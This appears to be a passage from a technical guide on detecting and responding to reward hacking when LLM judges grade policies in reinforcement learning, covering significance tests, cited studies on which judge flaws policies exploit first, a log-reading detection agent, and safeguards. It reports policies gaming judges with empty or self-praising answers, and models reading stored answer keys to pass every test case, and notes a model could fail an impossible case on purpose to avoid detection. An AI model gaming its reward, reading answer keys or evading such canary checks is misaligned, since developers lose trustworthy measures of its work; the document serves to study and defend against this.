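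People can do this kind of labelling consistently when they know what to look for. Five members of the team that built CHERRL, the training environment in which a policy learned to praise itself for a bonus, labelled 120 outputs without seeing the training step or the reward. They marked a known shortcut as absent, weak or dominant in each output. Wang and colleagues report that all five agreed on 85 outputs, and that their labels were at most one level apart on 34 of the other 35. Deciding whether an unfamiliar answer is correct may be much harder.

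### Could the growth be due to chance?

In the example, the judge preferred the failing answer on 120 of the 200 prompts that only the opponent passed. The standard error of that 60% is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

The standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 67%. With only 20 split pairs, the standard error would be 11 points and the interval would include 50%. A saturated check leaves few split pairs, so even an evaluation with thousands of prompts may have too few for a precise estimate.

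To test whether the judge's errors have become more common, one should compare verdicts on the same prompts before and after training. *McNemar's test* does this by ignoring every prompt with the same outcome both times. Let *b* be the number of prompts on which the judge preferred the policy's failing answer to a passing one only after training, and *c* the number on which it did so only before. If training made no difference, *b* and *c* should be about equal. The test statistic is:

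$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Suppose that 15 of the 40 errors before training were on prompts that also had errors afterwards. Then *c* is 25, *b* is 105, and the statistic is 80²/130, or about 49. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is a very poor explanation. With about a tenth as many prompts, *b* might be 10 and *c* might be 3. The exact version of the test is better for such small counts. It gives the probability that 13 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly, which is about 9%, so a rise of similar size could easily be chance.

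McNemar's test needs a yes-or-no outcome for each prompt. The gap also includes ties and half-wins, so a *bootstrap* suits it better. A program draws 1,000 prompts at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculates how much the gap has grown. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. The program has to keep all of a prompt's verdicts together, across both orders and both checkpoints, because they are not independent. In the example, the interval for the growth would be roughly 11 to 19 points if the verdicts before and after training were unrelated, and narrower if they tended to agree.

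Both methods account only for the choice of prompts, not for variation between training runs. Zhou's five runs with Gemma differed even though they started from the same model, so a conclusion about a training method needs several runs. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* repeated its runs and compared their true reward with that of an exact-reward control. With one flawed grader, the policy lost true reward in every repeat, and the loss was statistically significant in most.

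### What the two curves can look like

The direction each measure moves suggests some explanations but rules out few of them. Both figures in the table describe the same outputs, and the opponent stays fixed.

| Pattern during training | Possible readings | What to look at next |
|---|---|---|
| Judge up, check flat | The policy exploits the judge; its answers improve in ways the check doesn't test; or the check is saturated | Whether the growth comes from split pairs, and what changed in pairs where both answers pass or both fail |
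| Judge up, check down | The policy exploits the judge; the check rejects a new but acceptable format; or the judge and the check apply different criteria | The answers that have started to fail, and a looser version of the check |
| Check up, judge down | The policy exploits the check; it meets the check's requirements at the expense of quality; or the judge dislikes a harmless change of style | The answers that have started to pass, and whether they do what the prompt asked |
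| Both up | The answers are better; the policy exploits both measures; or it improves and exploits the judge at the same time | A stricter check, new tasks and a review by people |

The strongest sign of exploitation is that the judge's scores rise while scores on the check fall, because a judge with fixed error rates can't produce that pattern if the check measures accuracy. But the result can depend on which check is used. For example, the Skywork-trained model's pass rate fell only under the strict rules.

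When both rise, it helps to compare how much each rises. For example, the rules confirmed only about a sixth of the rise in CUAJudge's pass rate.

### Finding when exploitation begins

A developer who tests 30 checkpoints will sometimes see a jump by chance. Lyu, Zhao and Qin guard against this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* by requiring a rise that lasts. They trained a policy on mathematics problems with GRPO and had it answer 100 test problems twice every 10 steps. They looked for 14 known types of answer that contain no real mathematics but that some judges accept. For each type, they measured the share of the 200 outputs that belonged to it, failed the hidden check, and passed the judge. They count an *exploitation event* when that share is at least 5 percentage points higher than at step 0 in two consecutive evaluations, and they date the event from the first of the two.

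The choice of 5 points as the threshold made little difference. In the 24 runs with the study's four main judges, nine events met this definition. The count was also nine with a threshold of 10 points, and it was 12 with a threshold of 2.5 points in a single evaluation.

The study had 36 main runs with a small Qwen2.5 policy and seven judges, which compared the policy's answers with a reference. On its own, the policy gave an answer of one of the 14 types in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore added such answers, in varying amounts, to the data used to prepare the policy for 33 of the runs. Exploitation occurred in 12 of those runs and in none of the three control runs, which had no added examples.

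They wanted to know which flaw in a judge a policy would exploit first. Their prediction multiplies how often the policy already produces a type of answer by how often the judge accepts it:

$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times \text{frequency} \times \text{acceptance rate}$$

The policy writes 256 responses in each training step, so exposure is the number of wrongly rewarded responses of a given type expected per step at the start. In one of the study's later runs, the policy produced one type 2.13% of the time and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, for an exposure of 3.3. The judge accepted another type 90% of the time, but the policy produced it only 0.59% of the time, so its exposure was 1.4. The policy exploited the first type from step 60.

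In the 12 main runs with exploitation, the policy always exploited the flaw with the highest exposure first. Acceptance rate alone identified that flaw in six runs, and frequency alone did so in two. An exact McNemar test on the six runs where exposure was right and acceptance rate was wrong gives a p-value of 2 × (½)⁶, or 0.031. The evidence is a little weaker than this p-value suggests, because the 12 runs began from only three different starting policies. But exposure was also right in six more runs, each with its own starting policy, where either acceptance rate or frequency pointed to a different flaw.

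An accurate judge can still be a bad choice for training, because accuracy on ordinary answers is weak evidence of how the judge will treat the few strange answers that training can make common. One judge had a balanced accuracy of 97.9% on the policy's ordinary answers, yet policies exploited it in all three runs with hard problems. The model it was built from was less accurate, at 93.3%, but policies exploited it in only one run out of three.

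Every exploitation event occurred on hard problems. In seven cases, a policy exploited a judge on hard problems but not on easy ones. On a hard problem, a fake answer that the judge accepts may be one of the few in its group to earn any reward. Lyu and colleagues calculate that it received about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on an easy problem. Developers who watch for exploitation should therefore include problems that the policy usually gets wrong.

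The method can only predict the use of flaws that someone has already thought to test. The experiments also used one small policy, trained for only 300 steps, and in the main runs the added examples made up about a quarter of the preparation data. Larger policies may find flaws outside the 14 types.

Wang and colleagues used the gap and a second signal to identify the step at which exploitation began in CHERRL. The average reward with the bonus had to exceed the reward without it by a set amount, and the known shortcut had to appear in a set share of the high-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds for each run and used the step that came up most often.

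When the bonus was for self-praise on instruction-following prompts, all 12 combinations put the start of exploitation between steps 478 and 492. When it was for a particular three-part format, the estimates ranged from step 301 to step 443. The policy adopted that format gradually, so the estimated start depends heavily on the threshold. No exploitation emerged in two of the eight pairings of bias and task.

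They then tested whether a model could find these starting points from the training logs alone. Their detection agent saw the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus or the correct starting points. It compared early answers with late ones, formed a hypothesis about what had changed, measured the suspected change with small programs and narrowed down the step where it began.

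The better of two versions detected exploitation in all six runs where it occurred. In five of them, its estimate was at most 16 steps off. In the sixth, which used the three-part format, it was 82 steps late but still within the range that the different thresholds gave. Simpler monitors, which judged three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps without comparing steps, missed the exploitation in three of the six runs, and showing them the scores didn't help.

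This is promising for tasks without a rule-based check, because the agent needed no second measure of quality. The comparison over time probably mattered, though the agent could also read more answers and run programs. The test used only runs in which exploitation had occurred, so it doesn't show how often the agent would mistake a real improvement for exploitation.

### Responding to a confirmed gap

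If the flaw that the policy found is fixed, the policy may soon find another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that blocked one type of empty answer, and the policy still exploited the judge in all four. In two of them, the rule blocked the flaw that the policy had exploited first in the original run, but this delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps.

Rewriting the judge's instructions may not help much either. Wahi refined the instructions of a judge that rated 54 code repositories over four rounds, and the judge's exact agreement with the reference scores fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. A fifth change, which made the judge give its reasons before its score, raised agreement to 51.9% without altering the criteria. Most of the reference scores came from another model, so these figures only partly measure agreement with people.

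A judge that tries to solve the problem before grading can resist exploitation if it succeeds. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports that this approach stopped exploitation on one coding task but made outcomes worse on a task the judge couldn't solve.

Developers can also let the check override the judge. The check then helps shape the policy, so they need a different check to find out whether the remedy works.

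Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, let the judge compare only attempts with the same result under the check. Their policies learned to fix software bugs, and unit tests decided whether each attempt passed. When several attempts at the same bug failed, the current policy acted as the judge and compared them in pairs. It looked for signs of progress, such as searching the right part of the code. As the judge, it could also see a correct fix, which it didn't have when making the attempts.

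The comparisons gave failed attempts an extra reward between −0.15 and +0.15, while every passing attempt received 1. A failed attempt could never earn more than a passing one, whatever the judge preferred. The judge also never compared a passing attempt with a failed one, so it could not prefer the failed one.

| Policy and training steps | Tests only | Tests and comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 270 steps | 31.0% | 33.2% |
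| Qwen3-14B, 400 steps | 32.1% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, 270 steps | 34.4% | 35.5% |

The figures are pass rates on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three evaluations. The gain for the larger policy is within the variation between evaluations, and Wu and colleagues do not report how much results vary between repeated training runs. But when they gave the smaller policy random extra rewards of the same size, its pass rate after 270 steps was 30.9%, so the judge's preferences seem to have been useful.

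The method limits what a policy can gain from the judge's errors but doesn't eliminate it. If every attempt fails, the judge's comparisons are the only source of reward, and a policy could learn to make failed attempts look promising. Keeping these rewards small may not prevent this, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation within the group, which scales small differences up to the usual size. The unit tests can also be wrong, as the audits of SWE-bench Verified showed, and the judge can't correct them.

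Wahi's system gives fixed rules a similar veto over a judge. An optimizer proposes changes to a model's instructions, and programs check each proposal before a judge reviews it. The judge can't approve a change that a program has rejected. If the programs and the judge all accept a change, the system applies it, retests the model, and reverses the change if the pass rate has fallen.

Wahi adopted this arrangement after the episode described earlier, in which an optimizer raised the pass rate by using keywords the judge rewarded. The model had not become more precise at finding defects.

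In about 50 rounds of optimization, the safeguards rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of them had passed the programs' checks and the judge's review but then made the measured results worse, in one case lowering the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three other proposals would have told the model to read files or run commands.

Wahi counts all 13 as harmful changes that the safeguards prevented, but two were proposals with too many examples, and the optimizer's own instructions had allowed that many. Wahi also didn't compare the system with one that lacked the safeguards. For some of the contract tasks, a judge decided whether the model's answers passed, so the final test could share the weakness the system was supposed to control.

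One of the safeguards, a test case that no honest answer can pass, can catch cheating that raises every score. An example is a contract whose answer key wrongly treats an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. In early experiments, models found stored copies of the answer key and passed all 47 cases in a set, including the impossible one. When Wahi removed their access to the files, the pass rate was 68.1%. A model could avoid detection by failing the impossible case on purpose, though Wahi hasn't seen one do so.
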